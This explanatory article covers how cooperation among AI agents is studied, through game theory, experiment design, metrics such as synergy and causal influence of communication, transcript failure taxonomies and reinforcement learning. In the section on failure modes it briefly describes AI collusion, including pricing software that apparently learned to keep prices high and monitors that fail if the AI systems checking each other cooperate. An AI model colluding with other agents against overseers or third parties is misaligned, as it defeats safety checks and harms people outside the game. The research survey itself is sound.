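# How cooperation between AI agents emerges and breaks down

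## Coordination, cooperation and the games used to study them

A multi-agent system is two or more AI agents that share an environment and affect one another's results. They may write one piece of software together, bargain on behalf of different owners, or trade in the same market. The system's performance depends partly on each agent's ability and partly on how well the agents' choices fit together. To study how choices fit together, researchers borrow most of their concepts from game theory, the branch of mathematics about choices whose results depend on what others choose.

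### What an agent is

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. Software gives the model a goal and a description of the situation, the model replies with an action (such as a search, a command or a message), and the software carries out the action and returns the result. This repeats until the task ends. A record of earlier steps serves as memory.

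Definitions of "agent" differ. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans, adaptively perform tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and act on its environment with little or no human oversight. Its examples of such action include delegating tasks to other agents. It reserves the term "AI model" for the underlying program, a useful distinction because ten agents may all run on one model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines an agent as a system in which a language model directs its own steps and tool use, unlike a workflow, where code written in advance fixes the path.

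*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 deployed products. To be included, a product had to run with limited supervision, pursue complex goals, change things in its environment and handle varied tasks. In practice this meant, among other things, making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. Much of the evidence on cooperation comes from models that would fail these tests, because they read the rules of a game and answer with a single letter. Researchers call these models agents too, so applying results from games to deployed products requires some caution.

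An agent usually acts for a person or organisation, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls the principal. Agents with the same principal can have exactly the same goal, while those with different principals usually have goals that partly overlap.

### Pure coordination

Agents coordinate when they fit their actions together, whether or not their interests conflict. They cooperate when they act for a joint benefit, often at some personal sacrifice or risk. The difference is easiest to see in games small enough to write out in full.

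Suppose two agents have each written half of a document and must save the halves in the same folder. They have two equally good folders to choose from and cannot exchange messages. Each agent earns 1 if they choose the same folder and 0 otherwise. In this table and those that follow, the first number is agent A's payoff and the second is agent B's.

| | B picks folder 1 | B picks folder 2 |
|---|---|---|
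| **A picks folder 1** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A picks folder 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. We can find the equilibria by checking, for each cell of the table, whether either agent would earn more by switching while the other stays put. If both agents pick folder 1, an agent that switches drops from 1 to 0, so that cell is an equilibrium. The cell where both pick folder 2 is also an equilibrium, but the two mismatched cells are not.

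The agents want the same thing, and neither loses anything by helping the other. They can still fail to coordinate because the payoffs give them no reason to prefer either folder. A should choose folder 1 only if it thinks B is more likely than not to choose it too, and B faces the same problem in predicting A. A message would solve this. Hammond and colleagues point out that when agents have identical preferences, one can announce its choice and the rest can follow, since the leader has no reason to lie. Without messages, the agents need a convention or some shared history.

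### The stag hunt

In the stag hunt one equilibrium is better than the other, and also riskier. The story comes from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a deer only if all of them stay at their posts, and any of them may be tempted away by a passing hare. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gives the two-person version these payoffs:

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
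| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, since a hunter who switches to hare lowers its payoff from 4 to 3. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, since a hunter who switches to stag lowers its payoff from 3 to 0. A's best choice therefore depends on what it expects B to do. If B hunts stag with probability *p*, A's expected payoff from hunting stag is 4 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 4*p*, while its payoff from hunting hare is 3 whatever B does. Stag is the better choice only if 4*p* > 3, which means *p* must be above 3/4.

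That threshold is high enough to deter an agent that has no idea what its partner will do. Such an agent puts *p* at 1/2, so it expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare. It hunts hare, even though both agents would most prefer the joint stag hunt. Game theorists therefore call hare the risk-dominant equilibrium. Skyrms concludes that rational players can reach the better equilibrium but "need a measure of trust to do so".

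Larger groups make the problem harder. David Hume observed that two neighbours may easily agree to drain a meadow, while a thousand could hardly do it. The same is true of a stag hunt in which the stag escapes unless everyone takes part. If each partner joins independently with the same probability, that probability must exceed about 0.91 in a hunt of four before stag is worth the risk. It must exceed about 0.97 in a hunt of ten, and 0.9997 in a hunt of a thousand.

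*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports a stag hunt among agents built on four families of language model. Without messages, the agents never coordinated on the stag. When each agent could send one word beforehand, nearly half of the attempts still failed. An agent facing three unfamiliar partners has a good reason to hunt hare, so the failure without messages could reflect caution rather than inability. The paper therefore goes too far in taking that failure as proof that such agents have no innate ability to coordinate in this setting.

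### The prisoner's dilemma

In both games so far, an agent that is sure of its partner has every reason to join in. The prisoner's dilemma removes that reason. Its name comes from a story of two arrested partners, each of whom gets a lighter sentence by testifying against the other. Each agent either cooperates or defects, defection being the selfish choice:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
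| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A earns 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does. If B cooperates with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 3*p* from cooperating and 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p* from defecting. The advantage of defecting is 1 + *p*, so it grows as A becomes more confident that B will cooperate. In the stag hunt, by contrast, enough confidence that B will cooperate makes cooperation A's best choice.

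The same reasoning holds for B. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and it gives each agent a payoff of 1 instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. A social dilemma is a situation like this one, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all end up worse off if everyone does so. Repeated play can change these incentives, because a partner can respond to a defection in later rounds.

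An equilibrium describes what agents would do if they cared only about the payoffs in the table. People often depart from it. In single-round experiments, they cooperate about 37 per cent of the time, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026). A language model receives the payoffs as text and may not try to maximise them.

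Affonso tested 25 language models on 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. The models' scores in the games Affonso classed as coordination were fairly close, from 0.62 to 0.85, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. This suggests that coordination and cooperation are separate abilities, since the models that rarely cooperated were not correspondingly poor at coordination.

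The comparison has two weaknesses. The coordination score pools quite different games, including two stag hunts and matching pennies, which one player wins by failing to match the other. The two models also faced different opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 met only fixed strategies, such as a program that always defects, while GPT-5 Nano also met other language models. But the opponents do not explain the gap in cooperation, because in rounds that followed a cooperative move by the other side, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.1 per cent.

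### The public goods game

The public goods game extends the social dilemma to a group, and lets each agent choose how much to give. Every agent starts with the same endowment and pays any part of it into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all members, whatever each has paid in. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, write the payoff of agent *i* as

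π*ᵢ* = (*e* − *cᵢ*) + α × (sum of all contributions) / *N*,

where *e* is the endowment, *cᵢ* the agent's own contribution, α the multiplier and *N* the number of agents.

Take four agents with 10 units each and a multiplier of 1.6. If all four contribute everything, the pool of 40 grows to 64 and each agent receives 16. If one agent keeps its 10 units while the others contribute, the pool of 30 grows to 48 and pays 12 to everyone. The contributors end with 12 and the free-rider with 22. The full range, for agents that give all or nothing, is as follows:

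| Number of other agents that contribute | Payoff for contributing 10 | Payoff for contributing 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 14 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 16 | 22 |

Keeping the money is better by 6 units in every row. Each unit an agent contributes returns only 1.6 / 4 = 0.4 units to that agent, so it loses 0.6 while the group as a whole gains 0.6. In the only equilibrium, nobody contributes and everyone stays at 10. When only two of the four contribute, those two end up with 8 each, which is less than they would have had if nobody had contributed.

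The dilemma exists only while the multiplier is between 1 and the number of agents. Below 1, contributions reduce the group's total payoff. Above the number of agents, each agent gets back more than it contributes, so it will contribute out of self-interest. A larger group lowers the giver's return. With the multiplier still at 1.6, an agent in a group of seven gets back only about 0.23 for each unit it contributes.

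Experimenters have long used this game with people, so human results exist for comparison. In *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, groups of four students played it with the same multiplier of 1.6 and 20 units each, which doubles the payoffs above. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also used this multiplier when they gave the game to language models. A related dilemma arises when agents take from a common stock, such as a fishery, instead of contributing to one.

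### Three ways to fail

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, based on the agents' goals and whether cooperation is wanted. They treat failures caused by incompetence or weak security separately.

**Miscoordination** is a failure to work together despite having the same goal. Driving on the left is as safe as driving on the right, but a driver used to one is a danger among drivers used to the other. Hammond and colleagues simulated a similar problem by training one language model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. They failed because their rules conflicted, even though each model followed its own rule correctly.

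Strictly, miscoordination requires agents to have identical preferences over outcomes. Two agents that both want a prize only one can win do not meet this condition. Two stag hunters do not quite meet it either, because a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0 while the partner still gets 3. The authors extend the term to situations like the stag hunt, where the agents have a large element of common interest.

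**Conflict** is a failure to cooperate between agents whose goals differ but aren't completely opposed. The paper's everyday example is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. This is convenient for one user, but if every assistant does it, nobody can get a table, even though many will be empty that evening. The paper counts an outcome as conflict if some other outcome would leave at least one agent better off and none worse off. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma qualifies, because both agents would get 3 instead of 1 if they cooperated. The outcome in which one agent gets 5 and the other gets 0 does not, because any change would leave the winner worse off. The definition doesn't take fairness into account, so a study that counts only this sort of conflict can miss exploitation.

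**Collusion** is cooperation that other people have good reason not to want. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted automatic pricing software. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which margins in markets with two competing stations rose by 28 per cent after adoption. The evidence is indirect, because it consists of prices, not a recorded agreement, but it suggests that the programs had learned to avoid undercutting each other.

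The petrol stations are also in a prisoner's dilemma. Keeping the price high is cooperation, undercutting is defection, and the equilibrium is a price war that both sellers would like to escape. If they do escape it, motorists pay more, but the payoff table doesn't include their losses. A high rate of cooperation in an experiment is therefore desirable only if it harms nobody outside the game.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to recede as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, but they think greater ability may make the other two failures, conflict and collusion, worse. Collusion also worries them because several methods for keeping AI systems safe use one system to check another, and those methods fail if the two work together.

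## How experiments are built and coordination is measured

With a payoff table, a researcher can calculate in advance what selfish agents would do, then measure how far a group departs from it. Researchers have no such table when agents write software together or set prices in a market. Experiments range between these extremes, and the more realistic ones usually give researchers less control.

### From payoff tables to live systems

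Games are easy to run, and the researcher sets every rule. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 openly available language models on six games. In the weakest-link game, ten agents each choose an effort from 0 to 10, and each earns twice the lowest effort chosen, minus its own effort. If all choose 10, all earn 10. If one chooses 2 while the others choose 10, the others each earn −6. The models came close to the best joint outcome 64 per cent of the time in this game but only 2.4 per cent of the time in a public goods game, so a result from one game is a poor guide to another.

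Simulated societies give agents more freedom. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) simulates a social network of 100 agents, each with a short biography and a fixed opinion on the regulation of advanced AI. Over 15 rounds, the agents could post, repost, reply or do nothing. They had no payoffs, so the researchers had no equilibrium to compare their behavior with, and many details of the design could affect the outcome. When each agent saw ten posts at a time instead of five, the share of interaction between like-minded agents rose from 0.542 to 0.568.

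In joint work, agents produce something that a grader can check. In the second part of the study by Kumar and colleagues, four teams of two or three specialised agents worked in sequence to analyse a dataset and write a scientific report, all on a shared budget. The researchers generated the data, so they knew the right answers. Models that put more effort into the weakest-link game also wrote more accurate reports, even after the researchers controlled for general ability. The games could help screen models with far less computing, as the median reduction was 67-fold in time and 38-fold in text processed. But the result is a correlation across models, and does not show that making a given model more cooperative in games would improve its reports.

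Live deployments have real stakes and participants whom no experimenter chose, but researchers cannot rerun them under different conditions. For example, nobody could rerun the German petrol market described above without the pricing software.

### Comparisons that isolate a cause

A team may succeed because its members work well together, or simply because each of them is capable. The solo baseline separates these explanations by giving one agent the whole task. The coordination gap is then

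gap = solo score − team score.

If one agent completes 80 of 100 tasks and a team completes 65, the gap is 15 percentage points. The comparison makes sense only for work that one agent could do alone, which rules out the prisoner's dilemma. It also requires giving both the same amount of computation, because a team of five usually generates much more text than a single agent, and extra text alone can improve an answer.

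In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026), eight copies of one Qwen3 model received private briefings on how to divide a public budget. Before and after the experiment, each copy answered a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. Copies that discussed the budget in pairs for 30 rounds changed their answers by a total of 1.68 points across five traits, compared with 0.76 points for copies that had only read the briefing.

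In a further condition, each copy wrote private reflections instead of talking, with the same number of calls to the model, and its answers moved by 1.45 points. About three quarters of the change that seemed to come from conversation therefore occurred without it. The difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), but with eight runs of one condition and five of the other, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

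Other comparisons change only one rule. Kumar and colleagues ran a game about a shared resource with and without a stage in which agents could pay 1 token to take 2 from a member of their own group. Any difference in how much the agents took from the resource must come from that stage. Experiments can also switch off communication or remove a lasting partner. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) includes a condition in which an agent learns that its opponent changes from round to round. An agent that cooperates only because its partner could retaliate later has no reason to cooperate there.

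Experimenters can test whether a pattern survives disturbance by changing something midway through a run. Suppose ten agents have all settled on the same folder for their files, and the experimenter replaces one of them with a newcomer that prefers another folder. The group's convention is holding if the newcomer switches to it, but was fragile if the others follow the newcomer. The experimenter also needs parallel runs without the newcomer, since a group may change its habits unprompted.

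### Cooperation rates and scaled payoffs

The simplest measure is the cooperation rate, the share of agents that cooperate in a given round:

*X*(*t*) = (number of agents that cooperate in round *t*) / *N*.

A cooperation rate of 0.5 can mean that half the agents always cooperate and the rest never do, or that every agent cooperates half the time. To distinguish these cases, a careful study also reports each agent's rate.

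Payoffs vary in size from game to game. To compare games, researchers can rescale the group's average payoff so that 0 stands for universal defection and 1 for universal cooperation:

*s* = (average payoff − payoff if all defect) / (payoff if all cooperate − payoff if all defect).

In the prisoner's dilemma above, mutual defection pays 1 and mutual cooperation pays 3. If one agent exploits the other, they earn 5 and 0, an average of 2.5, so *s* = (2.5 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 0.75. This is a high score even though one agent got nothing. Scores can also fall below 0. In the stag hunt, if one hunter goes for the stag alone and the other takes a hare, they earn 1.5 on average, less than if both had hunted hare, so *s* = (1.5 − 3) / (4 − 3) = −1.5. Some studies reverse the scale. Kumar and colleagues, for example, set the joint optimum at 0 and the selfish equilibrium at 1. Studies of shared resources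 also need to measure depletion, and studies of large teams need to measure overhead.

### Whether a message changes anything

Agents can exchange messages that sound cooperative but have no effect. Researchers ran into this problem before language-model agents existed. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019), Lowe, Foerster and colleagues distinguished positive signalling, where a message depends on what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, where the message changes what the receiver does.

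Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks on games whose payoffs changed every round. Each network could send a symbol before acting, and the symbols came to predict the sender's next move, as if it were announcing its plans. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random symbol before it arrived. In the games with two actions, the link between what a network sent and what it did was about as strong as before (0.198 compared with 0.202). The messages' usefulness could not explain this link, since no receiver saw them. The link arose because the same layers of the network produced both the move and the message. With separate networks for each, it nearly vanished (0.028).

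Their test for listening, the causal influence of communication, holds the game fixed, gives the receiver each possible message in turn, and records how likely each action becomes. The influence is

CIC = Σ *p*(*a*, *m*) log [ *p*(*a*, *m*) / ( *p*(*a*) *p*(*m*) ) ],

where the sum runs over all actions *a* and messages *m*. If the receiver acts the same way whatever it hears, every logarithm is zero. If it follows two equally likely messages without fail, the result is log 2, or one bit. By this test, changing the message made practically no difference in 89 per cent of the two-action games.

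The calculation has to be done within each game. A receiver that uses every message may still choose each action equally often across many games, because the best reply varies with the payoffs. A simple correlation between messages and replies across those games would then be zero.

Cutting the channel looks like an easier test, but a network may fail merely because a blank message is unlike anything it met in training. A plausible message with the wrong content avoids this. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, used such replacements on pairs of language models in which the sender passes on its internal numerical state instead of text. The receiver got the real message, no message, or a message about a different problem. The total effect of the channel splits into two parts:

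(real − none) = (wrong problem − none) + (real − wrong problem).

On a set of school mathematics problems, receiving any message at all lowered a small Qwen3 model's score by 6.17 percentage points, while the content of the right message raised it by 5.17, for a net change of −1.00. A researcher who only switched the channel on and off would have seen just the net change and concluded that the channel hardly mattered. Zhang and Emu also tried a message that the receiver generated for itself with the same computing budget, to check whether a second agent contributed anything.

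### Information that only the group holds

Tests that alter messages only work when agents have a communication channel. Agents can also coordinate without one by adjusting to a shared result, and some researchers look for this kind of coordination in the statistics of the group's behaviour. Their central concept is synergy, which is information that several agents hold jointly and none holds alone.

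The exclusive-or rule is the clearest example. Agents A and B each toss a coin and write down 0 or 1. The result is 1 if their numbers differ and 0 if they match.

| A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Somebody who sees only A's number learns nothing, because the result is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same is true of B's number. Somebody who sees both knows the result for certain. Mutual information, written *I*, measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Here *I*(A; result) = 0, *I*(B; result) = 0 and *I*(A and B; result) = 1. The whole bit is synergy. If both agents had copied the same coin toss and that toss were the result, each would hold the full bit and the information would be redundant. In general,

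*I*(A and B; result) = unique to A + unique to B + redundant + synergistic.

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied this to a guessing game. Ten agents each choose a number from 0 to 50, and the sum must equal a hidden target. They cannot talk, and they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. Ten agents that always guess alike can reach only multiples of ten, so the group needs some division of roles. For each pair of agents, Riedl measured how much their current guesses jointly revealed about their next ones. A second measure covers the whole group:

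*S* = *I*(group error now; group error next round) − Σ *I*(agent *k*'s guess now; group error next round).

A positive *S* means that the group's error predicts its own future better than the summed contributions of the separate guesses do. Redundancy lowers *S* because the sum counts shared information several times. Some coupling appears by chance, so Riedl recalculated the measures after shuffling the data in two ways. One swaps guesses between agents, which removes stable roles, and the other shifts guesses in time, which removes mutual adjustment.

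Riedl ran 600 groups of agents using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A third of the groups had plain instructions, a third had a personality for each agent, and a third had personalities plus an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. In the pairwise test, about 32 per cent of groups showed significant synergy, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance. The whole-group test is less convincing because only 3.5 per cent of groups passed it individually, and the evidence for synergy depends on pooling all the groups.

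The result also depends on how the analyst removes ordinary trends from the data. In one check, a simple correction left synergy in all groups except those told to think about others. A stricter correction, which subtracts the behaviour of agents that mechanically follow the feedback, left synergy only in those groups. Success did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Synergy predicted success only in combination with redundancy, which fits the idea that a team needs both different roles and a common aim. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends such tests because developers often say a team does better because the whole exceeds its parts, without checking. The recommendation is sound, but these measures aren't yet stable enough to settle a dispute on their own.

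### Coding failures from transcripts

After a long task, people can read the record of everything the agents wrote to find out what went wrong. The best-known scheme for classifying these failures is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, which Cemri and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* MAST has 14 kinds of failure, down from 18 in an earlier version of the paper, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, which drew on five systems and more than 150 tasks.

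| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
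| Task verification | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly |

The dataset has since grown to more than 1,600 annotated transcripts. To check that different people would apply the labels in the same way, three annotators independently coded 15 transcripts. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88. Kappa discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

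κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A value of 0.88 is high, though 15 transcripts are few for 14 categories. Cemri and colleagues also had a language model do the coding. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that the model agreed with experts 94 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. These figures imply that chance alone would produce agreement about 74 per cent of the time, which is plausible if most failures are absent from most transcripts.

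Later work suggests that identifying the main cause of a failure is harder. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) condensed MAST to four categories and asked three people with software experience to choose the primary one for each transcript. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.62. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that language models judging the same answers can also disagree about detailed causes.

The counts also depend on how a system works. Agents that never communicate cannot ignore one another's messages, so *Ask Your Advisor* warns against comparing failure profiles without accounting for how the agents communicate. MAST is also based on systems whose agents share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that keep private information and finds that three of MAST's 14 failure modes, such as losing the shared history, do not arise there. It also finds failures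 that MAST lacks, such as an agent never discovering that another has an ability it needs. When researchers code only failed runs, as in *Ask Your Advisor*, they cannot tell how often the same lapses occur in successful runs. To show that a lapse caused a failure, they would have to correct it and rerun the task.

### Wording and familiar games

Two prompts with the same meaning can produce different behaviour in a language model. Ye and colleagues tested this with the prisoner's dilemma above, played for ten rounds. They told each agent that it was strategic and wanted to maximise its payoff, either in a paragraph or in a bulleted list. Pairs of GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing the format in which agents saw the history of play had less effect,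 mostly moving cooperation by less than 10 points.

These effects are as large as many differences between models. In Affonso's study, for example, GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6 differed by 70 points. A comparison that uses only one wording can't show whether the models would rank in the same order under another.

Models' training data also includes discussions of the famous games, so models may reproduce the expected answer instead of responding to the payoffs. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models cooperated at or near 100 per cent of the time when the two actions were named "Cooperate" and "Defect", whatever the payoffs. When the researchers renamed the actions "Circle" and "Square", all four models switched to an unsteady mixture of both, which suggests that the high rate of cooperation was largely a response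 to the names.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports the same problem in psychology, where some classic findings appear in language-model agents only when the prompt names the original experiment. Many researchers therefore disguise their games with neutral labels such as colours. This helps, but a model might still recognise a game from its payoffs. Randomly generated games, which the study of "Circle" and "Square" also used, are a stronger safeguard.

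### How many subjects an experiment has

An experiment with ten groups of eight agents seems to have 80 subjects. But members of a group respond to one another, so their behaviour is not independent, and treating it as such makes results look more certain than they are. If *m* agents share a group and the correlation between them is ρ, statisticians divide the number of agents by

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ.

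Zheng and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.129 among their eight copies, which gives a design effect of about 1.9. At that level, 80 agents would provide as much information as roughly 42 independent ones. In other conditions the correlation was near zero or slightly negative, so treating the agents as independent would have caused little error. Researchers cannot know the correlation in advance, so counting each interacting group as one observation, as Zheng and colleagues advise, is a safe default. More runs of the same model also reduce uncertainty only about that model. Its results may say little about other models, since a bullet list had a 1-point effect in one model and a 77-point effect in another.

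### Groups that resemble people and agents that do not

Some researchers use agents as stand-ins for human subjects and judge them by whether the group's results look human. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond group results in comparing agents with people who had played a prisoner's dilemma on large networks. In each round, each player chose one action towards all its neighbours. It earned 7 from each neighbour if both cooperated, 10 if it defected against a cooperator, and nothing otherwise. One network was a regular grid of 625 players with four neighbours each. The other had 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours. In a control condition, the players' neighbours changed every round.

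The researchers tried nine models on the grid and kept a version of Meta's Llama 4, whose average came closest to the human figure. Part of the agreement on the grid therefore comes from that selection. As with people, cooperation among the agents fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, and it reached similar levels on both networks. The table gives the average share of rounds in which a player cooperated, and the standard deviation between players.

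| Network | Average, people | Average, agents | Deviation, people | Deviation, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 0.368 | 0.291 | 0.170 | 0.069 |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 0.292 | 0.238 | 0.209 | 0.047 |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 0.405 | 0.314 | 0.158 | 0.148 |
| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 0.322 | 0.361 | 0.209 | 0.089 |

People and the agents on the grid had similar, though not equal, average rates of cooperation. But some people cooperated often and others hardly ever, while the agents behaved much alike. In two of the four conditions, imaginary players who cooperated at random at the average human rate matched the spread of human behaviour better than the agents did.

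The agents also followed different rules from people. People's willingness to cooperate rose roughly linearly with the share of neighbours who had just cooperated. On the grid with fixed neighbours, agents that had cooperated in the previous round had probabilities of cooperating again that differed from the human ones by 0.39 on average. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random reduced the difference to 0.25, so a lack of human randomness explains only part of it.

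Such differences matter most when a researcher uses agents to predict how a change will affect people. When neighbours changed every round, people cooperated less on both the grid and the uneven network. The agents also cooperated less on the grid, but they cooperated more on the uneven network, so a forecast based on them would have wrongly predicted that people would cooperate more there.

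## How agents learn to cooperate or defect from rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule that sets how likely it is to take each action in each situation. Actions that led to more reward become more likely, and the cycle repeats, often millions of times.

Standard methods for learning from rewards suit an environment whose rules stay fixed. When agents A and B learn at once, each is part of the other's environment, and what A has learned about B becomes outdated as B adapts to A. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary. Independent learning ignores this problem, since each agent treats the other as a fixed part of the environment and updates only its own policy. Besides training, contracts and the choice of model also affect cooperation, and agents can conform without any reward.

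### Why independent learners defect

The prisoner's dilemma above, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, shows where independent learning leads. If B cooperates with probability *q*, A expects 3*q* from cooperating and 1 + 4*q* from defecting, as before. If A cooperates with probability *p*, its expected payoff is therefore

*V*(A) = *p* × 3*q* + (1 − *p*)(1 + 4*q*) = 1 + 4*q* − *p* − *pq*.

If A raises *p* slightly while *q* stays the same, its payoff changes at the rate

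∂*V*(A)/∂*p* = −(1 + *q*).

This is negative for every value of *q*, so A always learns to cooperate less, and by symmetry so does B. Suppose both start with a 0.5 probability of cooperating, and each update changes that probability by 0.1 times the rate. The probabilities drop to 0.35, then to about 0.22 and 0.09, and reach 0 at the fourth update. Each agent's payoff falls from 2.25 to 1, although each update would have raised the agent's own payoff if its partner had not changed.

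If both agents raised their cooperation together, each one's payoff would always rise, at the rate 3 − 2*p*. The difference from independent learning is the term ∂*V*(A)/∂*q* = 4 − *p*, which is the rate at which A gains as B cooperates more. Independent learning leaves this term out because A does not control *q*.

Repeated play should help agents cooperate if they remember the last round. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) gave independent learners enough memory to play tit-for-tat. Each policy had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. In their version of the game, each agent received −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection.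 The learners averaged −1.98 over 50 training runs, so they rarely learned to reciprocate.

### Dilemmas that unfold over many steps

In a game defined by a payoff table, an agent can cooperate with a single choice, but in other settings it has to learn a long series of small actions that amount to cooperation. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues built two computer games to study how agents learn this in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017).

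In Gathering, two agents move around a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. A collected apple grows back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and a rival hit twice leaves the game for a set time. Firing earns no reward, so an agent benefits only by having the apples to itself while its rival is gone. The researchers varied both delays and trained independent learners for 40 million steps. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful or absences were short, but fired often when apples were scarce or absences were long.

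To check that this was a social dilemma, the researchers took peaceful policies as cooperation and aggressive ones as defection, and matched them in every combination. The average scores fill a payoff table. Call them *R* when both cooperate, *P* when both defect, *T* for a defector facing a cooperator, and *S* for that cooperator. A game counts as a social dilemma if

*R* > *P*, *R* > *S*, 2*R* > *T* + *S*, and either *T* > *R* or *P* > *S*.

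If 2*R* > *T* + *S*, two agents get more reward by both cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. An agent may defect out of greed, when exploiting a cooperator gives it more reward than mutual cooperation (*T* > *R*), or out of fear, when being exploited gives it less reward than mutual defection (*P* > *S*). The prisoner's dilemma has both motives, and the stag hunt has only fear. Most of the dilemmas found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas.

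In their other game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and the reward is larger if both are close by at the capture. Some of its settings also gave a prisoner's dilemma, but larger neural networks made agents more cooperative in Wolfpack and more aggressive in Gathering. According to the researchers, the extra capacity helped agents learn the harder skill in each game, since hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. The networks were tiny by current standards, but the result is still a good reason to doubt any general claim that more capable agents become more, or less, cooperative.

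### Unfamiliar partners

An agent that does well with the partner it trained with may do badly with others. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduces a test suite for this problem, with 21 games and about 85 scenarios. Developers can train agents in a game as much as they like. The test then adds background agents that the trained agents have never met, and allows no further learning. In some scenarios the trained agents are a minority that has to pick up the background agents' habits, and in others they are a majority that has to cope with a few strangers. Other scenarios fill every place with copies of one agent, which exposes groups that depend on a fixed division of labour.

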